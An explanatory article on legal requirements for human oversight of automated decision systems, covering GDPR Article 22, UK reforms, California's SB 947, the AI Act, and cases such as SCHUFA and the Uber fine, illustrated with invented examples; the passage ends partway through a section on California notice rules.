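# Human oversight requirements for automated decision systems: notification, override and reversal

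## What the requirements are and why they exist

Human oversight requirements are legal rules for decisions about people that software makes or largely makes, such as who keeps a welfare payment, who gets a loan and who may board a flight. The organisation using the software must tell people in time, let a human overrule the software, undo wrong decisions, and give reasons to anyone affected who asks. The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and other jurisdictions have such rules, but their scope varies considerably from law to law.

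The rules apply to *automated decision systems*, meaning software that makes a decision about a person or produces a score or recommendation that largely determines that decision. These systems do not have to use artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, defines them to include systems based on fixed rules and ordinary programmed logic as well as machine learning.

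### A benefit stopped by software

Nora Brandt, an invented claimant, receives €120 a week in housing support from her city. The software company that built the system that checks her eligibility is the *provider*. The city is the *deployer* because it uses the system to make decisions. Brandt is the *affected person* because the decisions are about her.

| Day | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
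| 1 | Data | The city loads a file of wages from employers. One record belongs to a different Nora Brandt. |
| 1 | Output | The software links that record to the claimant, finds her income above the limit and recommends ending the payments. |
| 3 | Notice | A letter reaches Brandt: payments will end on day 17. |
| 17 | Effect | No money arrives, and she cannot pay the full rent. |
| 24 | Contest | She writes to the city that she has no job. |
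| 38 | Human review | An official compares the two records and finds the mistake. |
| 40 | Reversal | The city restarts the payments and makes good the loss. |

The *notification window* is the time between telling the affected person about a decision and the moment it takes effect or she can no longer contest it. Here it lasts fourteen days, from day 3 to day 17. If the letter had gone to an old address, the window would have been no use to her. Sometimes there is no window. *Technological Due Process*, Danielle Keats Citron's 2008 article on American government software, describes benefit systems in California and Texas that ended people's payments without prior notice, and parents wrongly listed as owing child support who received no notice before the state took money from their wages.

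A *reviewer* is the person who checks the system's outputs and can overrule them. An *override* occurs when the reviewer replaces, blocks or disregards an output. In Brandt's case, an official could have looked at the match before day 17 and blocked it at no cost to her. Nobody did, so the override came on day 38, after four missed payments.

Brandt could also have asked on day 4 why the city was stopping her money. An *explanation on demand* is an account of how a particular decision was reached, given when the affected person asks. If the city says only that her circumstances have changed, she can't tell what to dispute, but if it says that the software found wages from a bakery in another town, she can send proof the same day. The city could also give a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In her case, the payments would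 have continued without the bakery wages. Both kinds must be *faithful explanations*, meaning that they correctly state what caused the output. If a clerk wrongly guesses that she missed a form, she will fill one in and her payments will stay stopped.

An automated decision is hard to dispute when nobody has kept a record of how it was made. Citron gives the example of a Colorado woman who is staying with her sister and gets less in food stamps because the state's software does not class her as homeless. A caseworker may have misread the facts, or a programmer may have coded the rule wrongly. The cause may also be the caseworker's answer to an on-screen question about whether the woman was a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy called for. The woman cannot find out which of these happened, so she cannot know what to dispute.

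*Reversal* means cancelling the decision and restoring, as far as possible, the position the person was in before it. For Brandt, this means restarting her payments and giving her the €480 for the missed weeks, and perhaps the amount of a late fee on the rent. Someone must also unlink the bakery record, or next month's file will stop her payments again. The *reversal period* is the time during which a deployer can still cancel a decision and undo its effects. *Suspension of effect*, which means holding a decision back while someone reviews it, is simpler. If Brandt had contested the decision on day 10 and the city had kept paying until it answered, there would have been nothing to restore.

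### Two protections under one name

The official who could have blocked the output on day 1 works for the city. Brandt does not choose or instruct her and may not know she exists. Brandt herself has the right to ask for reasons and to *contest* the decision, meaning to request that a human reconsider it, but this right has no effect until she uses it. People call both the official's power to block the output and Brandt's right "human oversight", but a deployer can provide one and neglect the other.

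Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, find requirements for human involvement both before and after a decision in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article generally forbids solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so a human must take part before such a decision takes effect. Where an exception permits full automation, the affected person can usually demand human intervention afterwards. Lazcoz and de Hert tie the earlier involvement mainly to the deployer's responsibility for its own decisions, and the later intervention to the affected person's ability to contest the decision.

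Each protection catches mistakes that the other misses. Brandt knows that she has no job, but the official doesn't know this. The official, however, sees the files of people who never complain. Lazcoz and de Hert cite an argument by Reuben Binns that a complaints system favours those with the resources to complain, and that people who wrongly receive a benefit have no reason to object.

Requirements for notification and human involvement can also work against each other. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, notes that a deployer who adds a human to the process may claim that its decisions are no longer solely automated and that it therefore doesn't have to tell people about the automation. People who don't know that software was involved will find it hard to challenge its use. Levitina recommends that deployers always disclose the automation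 and describe what the human contributed.

Much therefore depends on what counts as human involvement. A *solely automated decision* is one taken without meaningful human involvement, even if a person formally signs it. *Meaningful human involvement* comes from someone who has the authority, information and time to change the outcome, and who uses them. If the city's official clears Brandt's file in four seconds along with two hundred others, the decision is still solely automated, even though she signed it.

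### Approving and monitoring

The city could program the software so that no payment ends until an official approves it, or so that every stop goes through after 48 hours unless an official blocks it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that these designs differ in kind, though they might look nearly the same on a screen. An official is a "gate" if the process can't produce a decision without her contribution. She is a "switch" if she watches a process that runs by default and can stop it or change its output. The common phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" refer to the same difference, but writers use them so loosely that Baum and Laux redefine them in terms of cause and effect.

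The designs differ in what happens by default when nobody acts, and both that default and who it harms matter. If the official is off sick, Brandt keeps her money under an approval button until someone returns to work, but loses it under a 48-hour veto. The approval button is harsher for a new applicant, because no first payment goes out unless someone is there to approve it.

If the process needs the official's click, she is a gate rather than a switch, even when she clicks without reading. Baum and Laux also distinguish variants of monitoring by whether the human can act before the individual decision takes effect. An official who reviews a day's batch of stops before the city releases them can still save Brandt's payment, however slow the work, while one who reads the logs at the end of the month can only improve later decisions. A manager might also set limits in advance, such as a rule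 that a match on name alone must never end a payment. That rule would have protected Brandt without anyone opening her file, provided somebody had foreseen the problem.

Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR requires only a gate, which a person who approves everything can satisfy. In their view, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, calls for a switch, meaning someone trained and placed to notice trouble and step in. If so, good monitoring may protect people better than empty approval. This is plausible, but Baum and Laux argue from definitions and measured nothing. The two articles also differ less in practice than their wording suggests. Lazcoz and de Hert show that, under official EU guidelines, Article 22 already requires a human with the authority and competence to change the decision, and that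 courts in Amsterdam have followed those guidelines.

Often one person holds both positions. The official who must approve each stop may also be the only one watching for faults in the software, so she is checking a process she is part of. Baum and Laux recommend a second, independent overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions. If one person must do both jobs, they suggest a design that shows her when her judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

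### Where the requirements come from

The European requirements began with a French data protection law of 1978. Few countries copied it until the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. Article 15 of the Directive required member states to give every person the right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or otherwise significant effects and were based solely on automated data processing intended to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

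Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, found two worries in the European Commission's drafting papers. In 1990 the Commission wrote that people would lose their influence over important decisions if institutions judged them by their "data shadow" alone. It later added that human decision-makers may give too much weight to the output of sophisticated software, because it looks objective and beyond dispute, and abdicate their responsibility. This worry from the early 1990s is close to what is now called *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output when other evidence shows it is wrong.

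Bygrave also saw that the word "solely" was difficult to interpret. A strict reading would cover no decisions, because humans write every program, while a reading generous to deployers would let them avoid the rule by having someone sign the decision. He proposed that a decision is solely automated if nobody actively assesses the software's result before it becomes the formal decision, regardless of who signs it. In his reading, even a successful objection gained the person little, because the deployer had to review its criteria critically but was free to keep them. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, authorities rarely enforced Article 15, and deployers easily circumvented it. The GDPR replaced the Directive and carried the idea over into Article 22, which spells out rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision.

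Citron started from due process in American constitutional law, which requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away something the law protects. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, that has included a hearing before welfare payments end. Citron argued that automation weakens both guarantees, because notices give no usable reasons when systems keep no record of them, and hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. Her "technological due process" would require every system to keep an audit trail showing the facts and rules behind each small step of a decision and who entered the facts. Agencies would train hearing officers about automation bias and require them to explain in writing, in detail, why they relied on the computer.

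Citron also found a flaw in how American courts decide how much procedure a person should get. They weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government. Suppose an expert charges $40,000 to trace a coding fault, and the claimant's benefit is worth $3,000 a year. The expert is too expensive for that claimant alone. But if the same fault has hit 2,000 people, correcting it once protects $6 million a year, and each additional claimant adds almost nothing to the cost. A court that looks at one case at a time counts the full cost of the correction but only one claimant's share of the gain. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) later extended the due process argument to scoring systems. They argued that regulators should be able to test these systems and that people should have a real opportunity to challenge decisions based on wrong scores.

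### What they are supposed to achieve, and the main doubt

The most obvious aim is to correct errors like the one in Brandt's file. A second is to protect dignity. Bygrave thought that being judged by a machine might, in some circumstances, be a significant harm whatever the result. For Lazcoz and de Hert, the most important aim is accountability, which requires a person in the organisation to take charge of the decision and be able to show that it was lawful, fair and accurate.

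These aims can conflict. If reviewers made more mistakes than the software, a deployer that cared only about reducing errors would want fewer overrides, but concern for dignity would still be a reason to let Brandt put her case to a person. A deployer will find it hard to tell whether its reviewer is doing any good if it never says which aim the reviewer serves.

The main doubt about these requirements is that human review may only appear to protect people. In the classic case, programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and payment amounts, even though caseworkers reviewed and finalised the decisions. The error rate in food stamp cases rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year later. Citron blamed automation bias and concluded that a system with a human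 reviewer differs little in practice from one without.

Her evidence suggests that bias was only part of the problem. Caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around faults in the system, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds, so many people had noticed the faults but could not change the rules. One rule that wrongly denied health coverage to women with breast or cervical cancer stayed in place for about two years, despite newspaper reports. Training caseworkers to be more sceptical would have done little about that. Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch errors when they do have the power to act.

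A powerless reviewer may be worse than none, because the deployer can shift responsibility to her. Levitina warns of "compliance washing", in which organisations satisfy the letter of the rules without protecting anyone. The EDPS also cautions against using a human to deflect accountability for what a system does. It advises deployers to presume that a system is deciding on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and to design their safeguards accordingly.

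## Working out which duties apply to a system

A deployer can work out its duties by asking five questions about a system, in this order:

1. Does the system make a decision about a person?
2. Does the decision have legal effects for that person, or similarly significant ones?
3. Is the decision solely automated?
4. If it is, does an exception allow it?
5. Which safeguards must the deployer then provide?

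The order comes from Article 22 of the GDPR. British law uses much the same definitions but no longer requires most deployers to qualify for an exception. Under a new Californian law, whether duties apply depends on how heavily the employer relied on the software, even when a human took part.

We can apply the questions to two invented systems. A car lender takes applications on its website. Software checks each applicant's income and payment history and grants or refuses the loan within seconds, without any employee seeing the file. A warehouse buys software from an outside provider that gives every worker a weekly score from 0 to 100. A clerk in the personnel office looks at everyone who scores below 40 and decides whether to dismiss them. Last year 300 workers fell below 40, and she dismissed 291 of them.

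### Finding the decision

The car lender's decision is to refuse or grant the loan, but the warehouse's decision could be either the score or the clerk's letter. A deployer that picks the wrong one may also answer the later questions wrongly. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), therefore advises deployers in its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) to consider the decision, its effect and the human's part in it together.

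One of the ICO's examples is a hospital whose software sorts arriving patients by urgency. The sorting determines who waits, so if nobody plays a meaningful part in it, the ICO treats it as an automated decision, even though a doctor later chooses the treatment. Another example that counts is an insurer's software that reads drivers' social media posts, classes the drivers as safe or unsafe and sets their premiums accordingly. Using AI to summarise a meeting usually doesn't count, because a summary rarely has a serious effect on anyone.

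A legal effect changes a person's rights or legal position, as when a city ends a benefit or an employer ends a contract. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. The car lender's refusals are therefore covered, and so are the warehouse's dismissals, which end a contract. If the warehouse used its scores only to send reminders about scanning parcels promptly, the effect would probably be too small, unless a third reminder led to dismissal.

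The same output can also affect one person more than another. The ICO notes that targeted advertising may significantly affect a child even where it would not significantly affect an adult. A deployer that assesses significance by imagining an average customer can miss these differences.

### The clerk who almost always agrees

Nobody at the car lender takes part in a refusal, so its decisions are solely automated. The warehouse will point to its clerk.

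The clerk followed the score in 97% of cases, but that alone is little evidence that she was careless. If the software were right about 97% of workers, a careful clerk would agree with it about that often. A careless clerk who overrode the score at random in 3% of cases would have the same record. Telling the two apart requires looking at what the clerk knew, what she was allowed to do and what she did.

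If her screen shows a name and a score, she has two minutes for each file, and she needs the warehouse manager's signature to keep a worker but not to dismiss one, her decisions are solely automated. If instead she reads the shift records and speaks to each worker, and she kept the nine because their scanners had been faulty, she is meaningfully involved. This is also true of the 291 dismissals if she took the same care over them. The test applies to each decision, so a clerk who investigates on Monday and clicks through a backlog on Friday has produced decisions of both kinds.

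A deployer that says a person was meaningfully involved in a decision has to be able to prove it. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of the four, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. A warehouse whose clerk reviews decisions carefully but keeps no record of the reviews could lose in the same way.

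### When producing the score is the decision

Under the EU Court of Justice's judgment of 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, known as SCHUFA, duties can also apply to companies like the provider of the warehouse software.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the result to banks and other businesses. A lender turned down a woman, named only as OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

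The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The Court held that it is a decision when the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low.

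The Court's main reason was to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duties under Article 22 and would not have to give the applicant the specific information that people can demand about automated decisions. The bank might owe her that information, but it does not know how the agency calculated the score, so she would get it from neither. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which means a deployer breaks it by taking a forbidden decision, even if the affected person never objects.

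Under this reasoning, the provider would be responsible for an automated decision about each worker the warehouse dismisses on the strength of a score. The judgment concerned payment scores, not work scores, so it should be applied here with some caution. Still, a dismissal ends a contract, and a worker who asks the warehouse how the software arrived at a score of 38 would face the same gap as OQ. If the warehouse had built the software itself, no second company would be involved and the outcome would depend on the clerk.

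The Court did not say how strongly a customer must draw on a score to meet the test. Following the score in "almost all cases" is enough, but it is unclear whether 70% would be. It is also unclear whether the test is met when a customer's staff review every file carefully and still nearly always agree with the score. A provider would be wise to ask its customers how they use its scores, since the test depends on what they do in practice. A contract term telling customers to make up their own minds will not help much if they don't.

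### Exceptions and safeguards in Article 22

The GDPR allows a solely automated decision with significant effects in three situations: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, it is authorised by an EU or national law that also protects the person's rights, or the person has given explicit consent.

The car lender will rely on the contract. Suppose it receives 9,000 applications a month and a manual check takes 40 minutes. Checking them all would take 6,000 hours, or about 40 full-time employees, so the lender says that it has to automate. But people who get their loan have little reason to object. If the software refuses one applicant in ten, the lender could let it approve the other 8,100 and have staff review the 900 refusals, which would take 600 hours, or four employees. The lender will therefore struggle to show that it needs to automate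 refusals, even though it can show that it needs automation to handle the volume. As Turki explains, an available human alternative that is equally effective can at present count against a claim of necessity.

The warehouse has a weaker case. It already employs someone to make these decisions, so it can hardly argue that a human could not make them. It cannot rely on consent either, because EU regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse what an employer asks of them. Unless a national law authorises the dismissals, the warehouse must give the clerk the information, authority and time she lacks, or stop dismissing people this way.

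Stricter conditions apply to especially sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and the deployer must have suitable protections in place. These conditions could apply to the warehouse without its managers noticing. If the software counts sick leave as low output, the score is based partly on health data.

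When the lender relies on necessity or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, the protections come from that law. A lender that provides these safeguards but has no valid exception still breaches Article 22.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for breaking these rules. The case began in 2020, when France's regulator, the CNIL, received a complaint from 171 French drivers through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The CNIL passed the investigation to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

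Uber's systems suspended drivers' accounts when they detected signs of fraud. Sterling (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, mentions drivers whom the software flagged for possibly taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Drivers could also lose their accounts, temporarily or permanently, because of low customer ratings. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022.

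The Dutch authority found that Uber violated the prohibition on fully automated decisions and did not tell drivers enough about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Uber has since stopped both practices. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the first finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". It adds that the decisions affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot take rides or earn money through Uber.

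The authority says that a computer sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings, but Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivation. Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review. A brief suspension can still be fully automated, so this second reply concerns whether the effect was significant. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, answered that drivers lost all their income "from one moment to the next".

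Uber also says its policies let drivers dispute a suspension. Under Article 22, that is a safeguard for automated decisions allowed by an exception, and a suspension made by software is still automated even if the driver can dispute it.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, but the 126 covers one year out of five and leaves out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority set the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, not per driver. A court may well reduce the fine because of the number of drivers affected, but that number has no bearing on whether a human took part in the decisions.

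Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Sterling notes that companies often get large fines like this reduced or overturned after years of appeals. Until there is a final ruling, the decision shows how one regulator interprets Article 22. An EU directive on platform work adds separate rules for companies like Uber.

### The United Kingdom permits most automated decisions

The UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. The UK government's guidance page *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* calls the result "a more permissive framework".

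Article 22A uses the same test of meaningful human involvement, and anyone applying it must consider how far the decision was based on profiling. *Profiling* means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their reliability or performance at work. The warehouse score is profiling, which makes it harder for the warehouse to argue that its clerk's involvement is meaningful.

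Article 22B contains the remaining restrictions. It keeps a version of the old rule for sensitive data. The deployer needs explicit consent, or else there must be a substantial public interest and the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A deployer also cannot take solely automated decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground that covers purposes such as preventing crime. Otherwise, it may automate significant decisions as long as it has a lawful ground for using the data.

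In France, the car lender must show that automating its refusals is necessary. In Britain, it does not have to show this if it uses no sensitive data, so it does not need the calculation about the 900 refused applicants.

Under Article 22C, a British lender must still give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards are close to the European ones, so an applicant whom a lender wrongly refuses has similar remedies in both places. However, the British applicant has no claim that a human should have decided in the first place. Police and other law enforcement bodies work under a parallel set of rules. They can set the safeguards aside for limited reasons, such as national security, provided that a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

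Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement, and which effects count as significant. The duties that apply to a system could therefore change without a new Act of Parliament.

Lawyers have objected to where that line falls. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the safeguards of Article 22C do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. The warehouse clerk might have plenty of time and full authority, read each file, and then follow the score because she trusts it. Her involvement is arguably meaningful. If so, a worker she dismisses has no right under Article 22C to learn about the score or contest the decision, even though the clerk would never have opened the file without the score.

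The EU's Article 22 has the same limit, but in the EU the SCHUFA judgment may allow the worker to pursue the provider. British courts may consider the judgment but are not bound by it, because it was issued after the UK left the EU.

For public bodies, Huq proposes to fill the gap with an older duty of reasonable inquiry. In the Tameside case of 1976, an education secretary had ordered a council to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools because he doubted that it could select pupils in time. The House of Lords found that he had not taken reasonable steps to check whether it could. Huq argues that an authority relying substantially on AI should likewise have to inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as whether the facts of the case are right.

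The proposal is sensible but would help only some people. Courts largely let the authority decide how much to inquire, and step in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig wonders whether this standard is demanding enough for AI, but Huq thinks it can adapt. The duty belongs to public law, so it would protect a benefit claimant but not a worker in a private warehouse.

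### California's line between "solely" and "primarily"

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, directly regulates AI-advised decisions, but only at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog essay that draws on law firms' analyses of the bill, describes two levels of restriction. An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer relies *primarily* on one, a human reviewer must first corroborate the output with other information.

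That information can include managers' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's output, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. The employer may not act on an output that the reviewer cannot confirm or finds to be wrong, misleading or incomplete. After disciplining or dismissing a worker, the employer must tell them in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the result. The worker can then ask for a description of the data the system used.

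In Europe, Article 22 does not apply to a decision if a human is meaningfully involved in it. Under California's SB 947, a human must check the output before it can be used, and the worker still has the right to a notice. SB 947 would therefore cover a decision by a conscientious clerk who trusts the score, if the score was her main reason, even though the British safeguards do not.

The parties will often dispute whether the score was the main reason for a dismissal. An employer can test this by removing the score from the file and seeing what remains. If the warehouse would still have had grounds to dismiss the worker, such as two written warnings from a supervisor, it can argue that the score was secondary. If only an idle-time figure remains, the warehouse relied primarily, and perhaps solely, on the system.

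SmarterArticles describes an Amazon case that shows that a formal power to override a system may have little effect. In 2018 a lawyer for the company told the US labour relations board that the system at a Baltimore warehouse "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon later denied that a system dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override it. In about a year, around 300 workers lost their jobs for inefficiency at the site, which had some 2,500 full-time staff. SB 947 would require a person to corroborate each output before the employer acts on it, so the option to override would not be enough on its own.

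The essay's main criticism is that the reviewer may end up checking the software's score against the software's own data. If the warehouse clerk confirms a score of 38 by looking up the idle minutes the software used to calculate it, she has checked only the arithmetic. A reviewer who asks the shift leader whether the scanner was working has independent evidence. Much will depend on which of these checks California's officials accept as corroboration.

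The law is also fairly weak on enforcement. Penalties go up to $500 per violation, and only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, so workers cannot sue under it. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notification requirements were unfocused. SB 947 requires notice only afterwards. California's privacy rules on automated decisions and Colorado's law are separate.

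### The AI Act depends on what a system is for

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including the human oversight required by Article 14, whether or not their decisions are solely automated. A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. The category covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and AI intended for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness and evaluating workers. The car lender's and the warehouse's uses both appear to be on that list, regardless of how well the clerk reviews decisions.

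The software must also count as AI for the AI Act to apply. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. If the warehouse score were just 100 minus the number of idle minutes, the Act might not apply to the warehouse, but the warehouse could still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

These duties do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The change has been in force since July 2026 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026. A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the Act. The European standards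 bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

Until December 2027, the car lender's main duties towards the people it refuses come from the GDPR. A deployer that buys a system now may well still be using it when the high-risk duties start.

### The proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR may also change under the Digital Omnibus, which is still a proposal. It is easy to confuse with the separate package on AI, which is already law.

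The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, published on 19 November 2025, would make two changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. It would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. It would also allow a decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise", meaning by a human. The Commission presented both changes as clarifications.

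EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The rewording could matter in doubtful cases, since courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. But the three grounds would stay the same, and the change to necessity would probably affect deployers more. The car lender could no longer lose simply because four employees could have checked its refusals.

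Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, applied the proposal to the earlier case of the four Uber drivers. Turki reports that they concluded Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even if a human could have made the decision. A court might still have rejected that argument, and the drivers would have kept the right to contest the automated decision.

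The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have changed their position on Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed a Council text from early 2026 that dropped the change to the article. By 21 May the article was back in a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). That draft again opens with the person's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, and it sets out the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. It appears to keep the Commission's point on necessity, since its preamble states that a human's ability to take the decision does not prevent the deployer from automating it. Where several automated methods would work equally well, the deployer should use the least intrusive.

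The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The text, document 14756/26, is 179 pages long according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Public debate has mostly been about cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data, and White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, does not mention Article 22. Deployers should therefore check the October document before planning around the May wording.

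Even the October text is only one side's opening position. The European Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments to consider and has not yet adopted a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to do so in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can start only after that, and the existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

### What is in force

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

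| Rule | What brings a system under it | Applies from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects | 25 May 2018 | In force |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated decision with significant effects | 5 February 2026 | In force |
| AI Act, general rules | Depends on the provision | 2 August 2026 | Mostly in force |
| California SB 947 | Employer relies solely or primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss | 1 July 2027 | Signed 30 September 2026 |
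| AI Act, high-risk duties for listed uses | Purpose on the Act's list, such as credit or work | 2 December 2027 | Postponed by Regulation 2026/1744 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties for regulated products | AI is a safety component or the product itself | 2 August 2028 | Postponed by Regulation 2026/1744 |
| Digital Omnibus, change to GDPR Article 22 | Would widen the contract exception | No date | Proposal; Parliament has no position yet |

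## Telling people in time

Once a deployer knows which laws apply, it has to work out whom to tell and when. People who are told later can do less about the result. A *pre-use notice* reaches people before the system handles their case. An *advance notice* comes after the system produces an unfavourable result but before that result takes effect. A *decision notice* comes after the decision takes effect.

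### What each notice is for

Nora Brandt's city could send all three. When she applies for housing support, a pre-use notice on the form could explain that software will compare her claim with employers' wage records, what happens if it finds too much income, and how to reach an official. She has no decision to dispute yet, but she can correct her details, request a human decision-maker if the law gives her that choice, or warn the city that another Nora Brandt lives nearby.

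The letter she received on day 3 was an advance notice. To be useful, it must state what the city intends to do and on what date, which facts about her and which rule the city is relying on, how to object and by when, and whether the payments continue while an official reviews her objection. She can then stop the mistake before it costs her anything.

A decision notice needs the same facts and reasons, plus the deadline for contesting the decision and what the recipient can do if she has missed it. By the time this notice arrives, she can only ask the city to undo the harm. Some decisions allow no earlier notice. An applicant to the car lender, for example, learns of a refusal when it happens, but he loses nothing he already had.

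The facts must be specific. *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016) reproduces the US federal standards for unemployment benefits, which do not let a state refuse someone with just the phrase "voluntary quit" or a ticked box. The state must explain, for example, that the person left their work with the company because they were tired of working, and that this is not a good reason under the law. The equivalent in Brandt's letter would be the name of the bakery, the weeks and the amount. A pre-use notice can't include these facts, since nobody knew about the bakery wages when she applied.

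### What the laws require, and by when

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a deployer to give notice when it obtains personal data. If the data come from the person, Article 13 requires the notice at the time of collection. If they come from elsewhere, as when the car lender gets a payment history from a credit agency, Article 14 requires it within a reasonable period of at most one month, or by the time the lender first contacts the applicant or passes the data on, if that is sooner. For solely automated decisions with significant effects, the deployer must disclose the automation, give meaningful information about the logic involved, and explain the likely consequences.

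Software can decide a case well before the one-month limit. The lender could obtain the payment history on Monday, refuse the applicant on Tuesday, and argue that it met the Article 14 deadline because the refusal was its first communication with him. Neither article requires a separate advance notice of a particular refusal. Regulators do enforce the duty to inform, however, and Uber's fine was partly for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions.

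California's privacy rules on automated decisions rely mainly on the pre-use notice. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such systems for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to meet these duties, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* (2025). The notice is due no later than the moment the business collects the data it plans to process. Fisher Phillips' *New California regs will impact your AI and privacy policies*, a law firm's guide, lists what the business must explain:

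- why it uses the system, and how the system reaches a decision
- how to opt out, and how the business would then decide
- how to get access to the relevant data
- that the business may not retaliate against people who use these rights.

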